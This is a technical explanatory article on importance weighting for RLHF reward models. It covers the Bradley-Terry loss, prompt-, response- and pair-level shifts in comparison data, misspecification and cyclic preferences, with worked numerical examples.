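# Prompt, response and pair weights for reward models trained on comparisons

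## What is a reward model trained on, and what can shift?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented this scheme as a way to separate learning what to achieve, which uses feedback from a user, from learning how to achieve it, which uses reinforcement learning. The separation saves labour because people don't have to judge every response the language model writes during training. But the reward model is trained on comparisons made beforehand, and the prompts and responses it later scores may occur with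 quite different frequencies than they did in those comparisons.

Importance weighting corrects for this kind of mismatch by counting some training items more than others, so that the weighted data resemble the cases that matter. With comparisons, the weight can be based on the prompt, on each response separately, or on the two responses jointly.

### The training steps

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Researchers call the model π a policy. Training starts from an initial policy, π_1, usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on example responses.

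In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the steps that later work commonly follows. Their task was to summarize Reddit posts. For each post they gathered several summaries and sent pairs of them to paid labellers, who chose the better one; the public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, r(x,y), they took a fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. In the last step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The current policy, π_t, is the model at a given moment in this step.

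Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score, β·log[π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x)], which is large when the current policy favours a response much more than the initial policy did. They did this partly to keep the policy from producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the mismatch was a known concern early on.

A reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls, an effect known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimized against smaller reward models trained on the gold model's labels, the gold score first rose and later declined. More labels help only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the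 best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Developers can collect new comparisons from π_t, as Stiennon and colleagues did over several rounds, but new labels take time and money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) therefore proposes keeping the old comparisons and reweighting them.

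### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

People do not always agree on which response is better. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons they checked. A reward model therefore has to predict a probability of winning, and it nearly always does so through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the idea that each item has a latent strength, a positive number, and wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power r(x,y), the formula becomes

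P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin, m, is the difference in reward between the two responses, and the formula depends on the scores only through m. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt therefore leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data determine the scores only up to a constant. This means a single score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

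To fit the reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This amounts to minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. Three margins show how the loss behaves:

| Margin (winner minus loser) | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
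| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

At a margin of 0, the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Raising the margin to 1 reduces the loss by 0.380, while lowering it to −1 increases the loss by 0.620. This difference grows with larger changes in the margin, because the loss approaches zero for large positive margins but rises almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative.

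A larger margin can also increase the loss. Suppose people prefer y to y' 73.1% of the time. A reward model with a margin of 1 in favour of y then has an average loss of 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313, or about 0.582. A margin of 2 gives about 0.665, because the more confident prediction is penalised heavily whenever y' wins. The average loss is lowest, though still above zero, at the margin that reproduces the actual preference rate, which here is 1.

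The distribution of the training data affects the fit because the objective is an average over comparisons. A comparison that occurs twice as often has twice the influence.

### Importance weighting

Suppose, for example, that half of a restaurant's guests come for lunch and half for dinner, but 80 of 100 completed questionnaires come from lunch guests. Lunch guests give the restaurant 4 points on average and dinner guests give it 3. The plain average of the questionnaires is 3.8, which is too high because lunch guests are overrepresented. The owner can correct this by giving each lunch questionnaire a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each dinner questionnaire a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is then (80 × 0.625 × 4 + 20 × 2.5 × 3)/100 = 3.5, which is correct for an even split of guests.

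The questionnaires come from a source distribution, q, while the owner cares about a target distribution, p. The importance weight of an item z is its target probability divided by its source probability, w(z) = p(z)/q(z). For any quantity ℓ(z), such as a rating or a loss,

E_p[ℓ(z)] = Σ p(z)·ℓ(z) = Σ q(z)·[p(z)/q(z)]·ℓ(z) = E_q[w(z)·ℓ(z)].

The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(z), so the equality is exact. Statisticians had long used this identity to estimate averages by simulation. Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied it to model fitting in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), where the weight multiplies each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of each label given the input does not (Kimura and Hino, *A Short Survey on Importance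 Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024). In the restaurant example, this means that the dinner guests who filled in a questionnaire must be representative of dinner guests generally. In Shimodaira's analysis, whether the weights improve a fitted model depends on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the truth.

The identity has one firm requirement. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on importance sampling, gives the safe rule that the source must assign positive probability to everything that has positive probability under the target. If the owner hands out questionnaires only at lunch, q is zero for dinner. Lunch questionnaires then have a weight of 0.5, and the weighted average is 2.0 because the dinner guests' half of the sum is missing. Rescaling the weights so that they average one gives 4.0, the lunch guests'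 average rating. The owner wants 3.5, and no other choice of weights would supply the missing dinner ratings. Items that occur in the source but never in the target cause no problem, since their weight is zero.

Language models appear to meet this condition automatically because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, their output layer gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. But many developers sample with settings that discard improbable tokens, which sets the probability of some responses to exactly zero. Even if every response is possible, some pairs may still never occur. For example, a team that always compares a model's summary with a human-written one will never compare two summaries by the model.

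### Three factors in the probability of a comparison

To weight a comparison one needs its probability under the source and under the target. A comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a label c recording which response people preferred. Its probability splits into three factors:

P(x, y, y', c) = P(x) · μ(y, y' | x) · P(c | x, y, y').

P(x) is the frequency of prompt x. The pair distribution, μ(y, y' | x), is the probability that responses y and y' are compared for that prompt, regardless of which wins. The label factor is the probability of the recorded choice given the prompt and the two responses.

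Pukdee and colleagues show how to separate the pair distribution from the label factor in data that list only winners and losers. For example, if response A beat response B six times and lost twice in 100 comparisons for one prompt, the pair accounts for eight of the 100 comparisons, so its frequency is 8%. People preferred A in six of those eight, a rate of 75%.

With S for the source and T for the target, the full importance weight is the product of three ratios:

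w = [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] · [μ_T(y, y' | x)/μ_S(y, y' | x)] · [P_T(c | x, y, y')/P_S(c | x, y, y')].

Suppose a prompt makes up 10% of the source and 20% of the target, so the prompt ratio is 2. The pair (y, y') accounts for 5% of that prompt's comparisons in the source and 15% in the target, so the pair ratio is 3. If people prefer y to y' with probability 0.7 in both, the label ratio is 1 and the full weight is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, whichever response won.

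The label ratio cancels in this way whenever people judge a given pair as they did before. Ackermann and colleagues assume this when they derive their weight, so they cancel the label probability from the numerator and denominator. The assumption seems reasonable for reinforcement learning, since a training run changes the policy and not the people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes it as a common abstraction, under which every pair has a stable preference probability and each label is a noisy sample of it. The paper contrasts this with the possibility that labels also depend on the rater's state.

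If the probability that y wins in the example dropped from 0.7 to 0.35, comparisons that y won would need a weight of 6 × 0.35/0.7 = 3, and those that y' won would need a weight of 6 × 0.65/0.3 = 13. A weight computed from the prompt and the responses alone can't take both values, because it is the same whichever response won. The datasets usually contain only prompts, responses and labels, so they provide little information for estimating such a change.

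### Prompt-level, response-level and pair-level shift

With the label ratio at 1, the prompt and pair ratios remain, and they can depart from 1 in different ways.

A prompt-level shift changes how often each prompt occurs but not the pair distribution for each prompt. For example, an assistant might receive the same programming and medical questions in different proportions. The weight is then P_T(x)/P_S(x), which is the same for every comparison that shares a prompt. Experiments often use a more extreme shift. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, with the same labellers for both. This isolates the change of prompt fairly well, but news articles have zero probability in a source of Reddit posts, so weights on exact prompts could not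 correct the difference.

In a response-level shift, the policy that draws the responses changes, but the two responses in a pair are still drawn independently. For two different responses, μ(y, y' | x) equals 2·π(y|x)·π(y'|x), where the 2 accounts for the two orders of drawing, so the pair ratio is the product of one ratio for each response. Lin and colleagues produced such a shift by keeping the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset and generating new responses with two versions of Llama 3, one of them already optimized on preferences. Reinforcement learning produces this shift automatically, because every update changes π_t. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error of RLHF with separate terms for the resulting mismatch and for the error from sampling too few prompts and responses.

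A pair-level shift changes which responses people compare with each other, and it can occur even if each response appears as often as before. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D. In the source, 40% of comparisons are A–B, 40% are C–D, 10% are A–C and 10% are B–D. In the target, A–B and C–D make up 10% each, while A–C and B–D make up 40% each. Every response appears in half of the comparisons in both, so the frequencies of single responses don't change. Yet the pair ratio is 1/4 for A–B and 4 for A–C. A new rule for choosing pairs is enough to cause this, such as a switch from random pairs to pairs of responses with similar lengths.

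The definition of response-level shift also simplifies how people collect data, because it treats the two responses as independent. Ackermann and colleagues assume that both responses come from π_1. Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written reference summaries and various baselines, so the probability of a pair depends on which sources the team chose to compare.

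Moving from one public dataset to another usually changes several factors at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that HelpSteer3 has considerably longer prompts and preferred responses than Anthropic's helpfulness data, and that the datasets it compares also differ in response origin and labelling rules. A drop in accuracy between them therefore cannot be attributed to any single factor. For a similar reason, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) had earlier examined unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*.

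Reinforcement learning is a simpler case because a developer can keep the prompts and the standard of judgment fixed while the policy changes. But it has no obvious target distribution of pairs, because in the basic procedure the policy generates one response and the reward model scores it alone. The target pairs could each contain two new responses from π_t, or one new response from π_t and one old response from π_1, and these two choices require different weights.

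## When does a shift change what the Bradley-Terry loss learns?

A shift changes how often each comparison occurs, so it changes the average loss that training minimizes. Whether the minimum also moves depends on whether the reward model can reproduce people's true preference probabilities.

### A reward model that can express the true preferences

Take one prompt and one pair of responses, y and y', and let p be the true probability that people prefer y. If the reward model gives this pair a margin of m, its average loss on the pair is

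ℓ(m) = −p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m).

The derivative is σ(m) − p, so the best margin is log[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of the preference. The full objective adds up these terms, each multiplied by the frequency of its pair, and an importance weight w multiplies them once more:

L_w(r) = Σ P(x)·μ(y, y' | x)·w(x, y, y')·ℓ(m).

If some parameter setting gives every pair its best margin at once, it minimizes every term of the loss, and so it also minimizes the sum under any positive weights. With unlimited data, the weighted and unweighted fits then agree on every pair that occurs in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove for the unweighted loss that if a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences, minimizing the loss recovers them on essentially all compared pairs. Comparisons of a with b and of b with c also determine the margin between a and c, because margins add up along a chain of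 comparisons. If the data determine a margin neither directly nor through a chain, reweighting cannot determine it either, as with the missing dinner ratings.

The argument holds only if the weight is the same whichever response wins. If a comparison instead has weight w₁ when y wins and w₂ when y' wins, the best margin becomes log[p/(1 − p)] + log(w₁/w₂), so the weights change the preference that the reward model learns. In the earlier example where people's taste had changed, weights of 3 and 13 turned a preference rate of 0.7 into 0.35, as intended.

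If people's taste has not changed, a weight that depends on which response won introduces an error. For example, if a developer weights each comparison by the winner's probability ratio alone, π_t(y_w|x)/π_1(y_w|x), the fitted reward is the true reward plus log[π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x)]. A response that has become ten times as probable then gains 2.3 points, regardless of what people think of it. A prompt weight and the product weight (the product of both responses' ratios) avoid this error because neither depends on which response won.

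With limited data, a shift still affects precision. Suppose two prompts have one pair of responses each, and people prefer one response 73.1% of the time in both. The developer has 1,000 comparisons for the first prompt and 10 for the second. The standard error of an estimated margin is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), which gives 0.07 for the first prompt and 0.71 for the second. If users mostly send the second prompt, most of the reward model's predictions use the less precise estimate. Giving those ten comparisons a weight of 100 each doesn't improve the estimate if each pair has its own margin, because the estimate depends only on the share of wins within the pair.

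If the two prompts share parameters, the weight can make the fit worse, because ten noisy comparisons then have as much influence as a thousand. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this point. For a large class of problems in which the model can express the truth, unweighted fitting on source data reaches the best possible error rate on the target, and weighted fitting needs more data. The error of the unweighted fit is of the order of Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target, which measure how much information one observation gives about each parameter. The error is therefore large when the target depends on parameters about which the source data give little information.

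### The loss as an average of divergences

A misspecified reward model can't give every pair its best margin, so it has to compromise. Pukdee and colleagues show what kind of compromise the Bradley-Terry loss produces. The average loss on one pair splits into two parts,

ℓ(m) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ σ(m)),

where H(p) is the entropy of the label, which no reward model can reduce, and

KL(p ‖ q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

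is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probability p and the predicted one, q. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. In the earlier example with a preference rate of 73.1%, the divergence at a margin of 2 is 0.665 − 0.582 = 0.083.

Summed over all pairs, the loss becomes

L(r) = constant + Σ P(x)·μ(y, y' | x)·KL(p ‖ σ(m)).

The pair distribution only sets the weights in this average. If the reward model can bring every divergence to zero, the weights have no effect on the minimum. If it can't, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss.

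Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They used 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses, and took the true scores from a small neural network. They then changed the preference probabilities so that no score could reproduce them, while keeping the best Bradley-Terry approximation the same. To achieve this, they let each response win more often against some opponents and less often against others, so that gains and losses cancelled once multiplied by the frequency of each pair. They trained reward models on both versions:

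| Training comparisons | Error in scores, original preferences | Error in scores, changed preferences | Error in probabilities, original | Error in probabilities, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

More data brought the scores closer to the same target in both cases but did not remove the misfit. After 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average with the changed preferences, compared with 2.8 points with the original preferences.

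The experiment confirms that the reward model learns the predicted compromise, but it doesn't show whether the compromise changes with the pair distribution, because both versions had the same one. The construction suggests that it would change, since the gains and losses cancel only at the pair frequencies the researchers chose. At other frequencies, the best approximation would generally be a different set of scores.

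### Win rates against the sampling policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the compromise more concretely. They give each response its own freely adjustable score and assume that both responses in every comparison come from the same policy, π. Consider how the loss changes when only the score of one response, z, changes. This affects only the pairs that contain z, and apart from a constant factor the derivative is

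π(z)·Σ_y π(y)·[σ(r(z) − r(y)) − P(z preferred to y)].

At the minimum this is zero. For every response that π can produce, it follows that

Σ_y π(y)·P(z preferred to y) = Σ_y π(y)·σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The left side is the rate at which z actually beats a random response from π, and the right side is the rate that the reward model predicts. The fit matches these averages (their Proposition 2), but predictions for single pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

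The right-hand side rises with r(z), so a response with a higher average win rate also has a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) connects this ranking to the Borda count, a voting rule, and traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A response can therefore rank first by doing fairly well against all the others, even if people prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

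Theorem 2 of Munos and colleagues follows from the same equation. If the reward model fitted under π predicts the wrong probability for y against y', we can form a new policy by halving the probability of every response except y' and giving the freed probability to y'. The win rate of y against the new policy is half its old win rate plus half its probability of beating y'. The old fit matches the first term but not the second, so a reward model fitted under the new policy must have different margins. Whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the preferences exactly, some change of policy therefore changes the fitted reward, although not every change has to.

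A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a prompt has three responses. People prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 80% of the time. The log-odds of an 80% preference are log 4, or 1.39, so an exact fit would need margins of 1.39 for all three pairs. But r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero, so no scores can satisfy all three. The fitted margins depend on how often the policy produces each response:

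| Shares of a, b and c | r(a) − r(b) | r(b) − r(c) | r(c) − r(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, almost 0% | +1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | +0.89 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.45 | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| almost 0%, 50%, 50% | −0.69 | +1.39 | −0.69 |

If c is almost never sampled, nearly all informative comparisons are between a and b, and a's margin over b approaches 1.39. If a is almost never sampled, b's margin over c approaches 1.39, and the score of a depends on its rare comparisons with the other two. It wins 80% of the time against b and 20% against c, an average of 50%, so its score must lie halfway between theirs. This puts a 0.69 below b, although people still prefer a to b 80% of the time. The order also reverses when the rare response has a 10% share, with a's margin over b going from +0.89 when c is rare to −0.45 when a is rare.

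Suppose the initial policy has the shares in the second row and the current policy has those in the fourth. The product weights are then 0.22 for comparisons of a with b, 4.5 for b with c, and 1 for a with c. Weighting the old comparisons this way produces exactly the margins in the fourth row. The reward model then has the correct average win rates against the current policy, but it isn't right about every pair, since it now predicts that a beats b only 39% of the time.

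Near-duplicates can have a similar effect, since language models often produce one answer in many wordings. If a set of candidate responses contains ten paraphrases of c and one version each of a and b, an even sample from it consists mostly of c. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight when many others resemble it. The loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. This has the same form as the product weight, but it is meant to cover the space of possible responses evenly rather than match the current policy.

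### Preferences that no score can fit

The pooled choices used to train a reward model can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses as y₃ > y₁ > y₂, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₁ > y₂ > y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing kept 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The best scalar score left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The excess is statistically clear but small. After allowing for noise, the best scalar score lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. The votes combine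 many prompts and people, and the items are whole language models, so the result is only weak evidence about how strong cycles are among responses to a single prompt.

A scalar reward can fail to fit people's preferences even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Xing shows that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. In one version of an example from the paper, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C. But the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so a scalar reward would need 2.4 for A over C, a preference of 92% instead of 60%. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the reward model ranks B above A. If C becomes very rare, the model ranks A above B.

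Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. When a large difference in quality is hard to notice, the vote on that pair moves towards 50% while votes on other pairs stay the same. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) also distinguishes misfit from intransitivity. It splits the preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part, and notes that intransitivity appears only when the cyclic part dominates.

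*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) constructs transitive preferences for which a suitable sampling distribution can put the best response anywhere in the learned ranking except last. For example, suppose the best of four responses beats each of the others 55% of the time, the second beats the third and fourth 95% of the time, and the third beats the fourth 95% of the time. If nearly all samples are the fourth response, the second and third win far more often than the best one, which drops to third place. The paper also proves that for some transitive preferences no sampling distribution yields the correct order, so no choice of target policy for the weights would restore it.

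### A reward model with too little capacity

The other cause of misspecification is a reward model that is too simple. Even if people's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the fit can depend on the pair distribution when the reward model can't represent the true reward function.

Suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0 and 1. Response a is formal, c is casual, and b mixes the two styles, which people dislike. The reward model has one parameter, θ, and scores a response as θ times its formality, where formality is 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. The margins of a over b and of b over c are then both θ, so the model gives both preferences the same probability. But people prefer a to b 73.1% of the time and b to c only 26.9% of the time. If 90% of comparisons are between a and b and 10% are between b and c, the best θ makes the model's probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1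 × 0.269 = 0.685, so θ is 0.78. Swapping the proportions of the two pairs changes the best θ to −0.78, so formality lowers the score instead of raising it.

A second parameter would solve this problem. If the scores could be set freely to 1, 0 and 1, the reward model would predict every pair correctly, and the proportions wouldn't matter. No number of parameters would help with the cycle of 80% preferences, as long as the model outputs one score per response.

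The same sensitivity appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO derives the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so limits on the policy also limit the rewards it can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and unlimited labels from an exact Bradley-Terry model. If comparisons of the first two responses greatly outnumber the rest, DPO learns the desired reward. With other proportions, it can learn the opposite or leave the policy unchanged.

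Limited capacity also removes the guarantee that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks one response above another when everyone prefers it. The guarantee holds if each response has its own score, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank the preferred response lower. All comparisons share the same parameters, so a strong pattern elsewhere in the data can override a unanimous preference. Win rates stop matching for the same reason, since matching them requires a separate adjustment for each response.

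### Why a moving policy makes the usual estimate inconsistent

Ackermann and colleagues base their case for weighting on limited capacity. They assume that a true human reward exists but generally lies outside the set of functions that the reward model can represent. Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the initial policy, π_1, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy, π_t. By the definition of θ*,

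L_{π_t}(θ°) ≥ L_{π_t}(θ*).

As the number of old comparisons grows, the usual unweighted fit approaches the performance of θ°. But once the policy has moved, reinforcement learning needs θ*. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the usual fit is inconsistent for all but the first policy update, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. The error carries over to the policy gradient, which determines each update, so training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and updates.

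They illustrate this with responses that are points in a plane and a true reward surface with many bumps. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole surface. It ranked pairs accurately where the initial policy placed its samples, but became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward eventually fell. After 200,000 samples, the researchers refitted the network with importance weights to concentrate its accuracy near the current policy. Its accuracy there improved, and further training raised the true reward.

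But the inequality allows equality. If the reward model can represent the true human reward, both θ° and θ* reproduce the true preferences, and their losses are equal for every policy that the data cover. The inconsistency therefore arises only if the model can't represent the true reward. The paper also gives an upper bound on the unweighted fit's disadvantage, and this bound doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. The disadvantage could therefore persist, but the bound doesn't prove that it does or show how large it would be.

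Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's pairs approaches that of θ* as comparisons accumulate, if the weights and losses are bounded. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest possible weight. They add that this result doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

### Does a flexible model make weights unnecessary?

Using a larger reward model could reduce the need for weights. Shimodaira's original analysis implied that weights are unnecessary when the model can represent the true relationship exactly, and current reward models are language models with up to many billions of parameters. If such a model can represent people's preferences closely, the weights remove little bias but still add variance.

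The reply is strong where the source has plenty of comparisons. But *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that over-parameterized and nonparametric models can still be misspecified, meaning that they don't contain the truth, and that this case had not been studied systematically. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* also supports weighting when the model is misspecified. It shows that under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, no method has a better worst-case error rate than the weighted fit, provided the weights are bounded. Which side is right therefore depends on how large a real reward model's misfit is compared with the noise that the weights add, and neither side's theorems determine this.

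Making a reward model larger also doesn't help when no score can represent the preferences. For these cases, Munos and colleagues propose a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't have to express that probability as a difference between two scores, so in the cyclic example it could learn 80% for each of the three pairs. Because it can bring the divergence to zero on every pair, the invariance for well-specified models applies again, and neither the sampling policy nor a symmetric weight changes the large-sample result. Munos and colleagues therefore expect preference models to be much less sensitive to the sampling policy than reward models, and suggest that developers could keep the same preference model across several rounds of training and update it with new data.

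The claim covers only ideal conditions. With an approximate model or a finite dataset, accuracy still depends on how many comparisons lie near the pair in question. It also depends on the model's capacity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trained preference models on cycles built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each response in a cycle beat the next on a different quality. A preference model with a two-dimensional representation failed to learn the cycles, even though it was designed to compare two responses.

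With a preference model, a developer must still choose which opponents a new response should face. In the cyclic example, a wins 80% of the time against b and 20% against c, so its value to the policy depends on how often it faces each. Munos and colleagues choose the opponents from a policy that changes during training, and aim for a policy that no other policy beats on average. The developer therefore chooses the distribution when using the model rather than when fitting it, and can change the opponents without refitting. Their summarization experiments don't measure whether this makes training more robust to shift, because they compare finished policies rather than models fitted to data from different sampling policies. Munos and colleagues also caution that a fair comparison with standard RLHF is difficult, since the two approaches use different learned models.

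## What does a weight on the prompt correct, and what does it leave alone?

When only the frequencies of prompts change, the full importance weight reduces to the prompt weight,

w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x).

### When the weight moves the optimum

Let L_x(r) be the average loss on the comparisons for prompt x. The weighted loss on the source data is then

Σ P_S(x)·w(x)·L_x(r) = Σ P_T(x)·L_x(r),

which is the loss on the target. Each prompt contributes one term, and the weight only rescales that term. If every prompt had its own parameters, a developer could minimize each L_x separately, and multiplying it by 0.25 or by 4 wouldn't move its minimum. Nor, as shown earlier, does a weight matter with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true preferences. The optimum can therefore move only when prompts share parameters and the model is misspecified.

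Even then, the weight doesn't change which pairs count most within a prompt, because it multiplies all of them by the same number. For example, if the prompt in the earlier cycle of 80% preferences has its own scores, no weight on that prompt can change the fitted margins.

### One length coefficient for chat and coding

Suppose a reward model scores every answer as θ times its length, with the same θ for chat and coding prompts. The true reward rises by 1 for each extra unit of length in chat and falls by 1 in coding. If the two answers in every comparison differ in length by one unit, people prefer the longer answer 73.1% of the time in chat and 26.9% in coding.

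If 80% of the comparisons are chat and 20% are coding, the longer answer wins 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 63.9% of them. The best θ is the log-odds of that rate, log(0.639/0.361), or about +0.57. With the shares reversed, it is −0.57. A developer who has the mostly-chat dataset but expects 20% chat and 80% coding prompts would give chat comparisons a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and coding comparisons a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which changes the fitted θ to −0.57.

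| Reward model | Coefficient for chat | Coefficient for coding | Average loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coefficient, unweighted | +0.57 | +0.57 | 0.812 |
| Shared coefficient, weighted | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.654 |
| One coefficient per prompt type | +1 | −1 | 0.582 |

Giving every answer the same score would produce a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted fit is worse on the target than having no reward model. The weighted fit is better, but it now scores short answers higher in chat, where people prefer long ones. With one coefficient per prompt type, the reward model fits both kinds of prompt exactly without weights.

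Weights based on the responses, such as those Ackermann and colleagues propose, have no effect when only the prompts change. The policy still answers each prompt as it did before, so every ratio π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x) is 1, and so is every product weight. The coefficient here would stay at +0.57.

### Weights for types of prompt

Most prompts in a preference dataset occur only once, so their counts are too small to estimate P_T(x)/P_S(x). A developer can instead group prompts into types, as in the example, and divide the target share of each type by its source share. This gives the correct weight if the mix of prompts within each type is the same in both distributions.

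*RM-OPD* (2026) uses a weight of this form for reward models that write out their judgments as text. Judgments are longer in some domains than in others, so equal numbers of prompts can produce unequal numbers of tokens. The method multiplies each domain's loss by the ratio of the domain's target share to its share of the tokens in the current batch. If a domain is missing from a batch, the method rescales the target shares of the remaining domains, since no weight can replace the missing data.

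Another option is to learn the weights. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with equal weights, train a reward model, and calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on a separate target dataset. They then adjust the weights and repeat. They used 155,577 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena users as the source, and science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. Learned weights reduced the loss on unseen target comparisons by 15%.

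This suggests that weighting can help real reward models, although the one in this experiment had only half a billion parameters. The result doesn't isolate the effect of prompts, because the weights can also reduce the influence of noisy labels. The labelling also differed, since the target labels came from qualified annotators and automatic checks rather than ordinary users.

### Reward levels across prompts

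Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to the reward:

r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).

Like the constant in the first section, c(x) cancels from every margin between responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore doesn't depend on c(x), whatever the weights, so weighting can't recover how good the responses to one prompt are compared with those to another.

In reinforcement learning this is usually harmless. Many algorithms subtract a baseline from each score, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels again. Adding c(x) also doesn't change the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy π_1. In that best policy, π(y|x) is proportional to π_1(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt,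 and scaling the probabilities to add up to one removes that factor.

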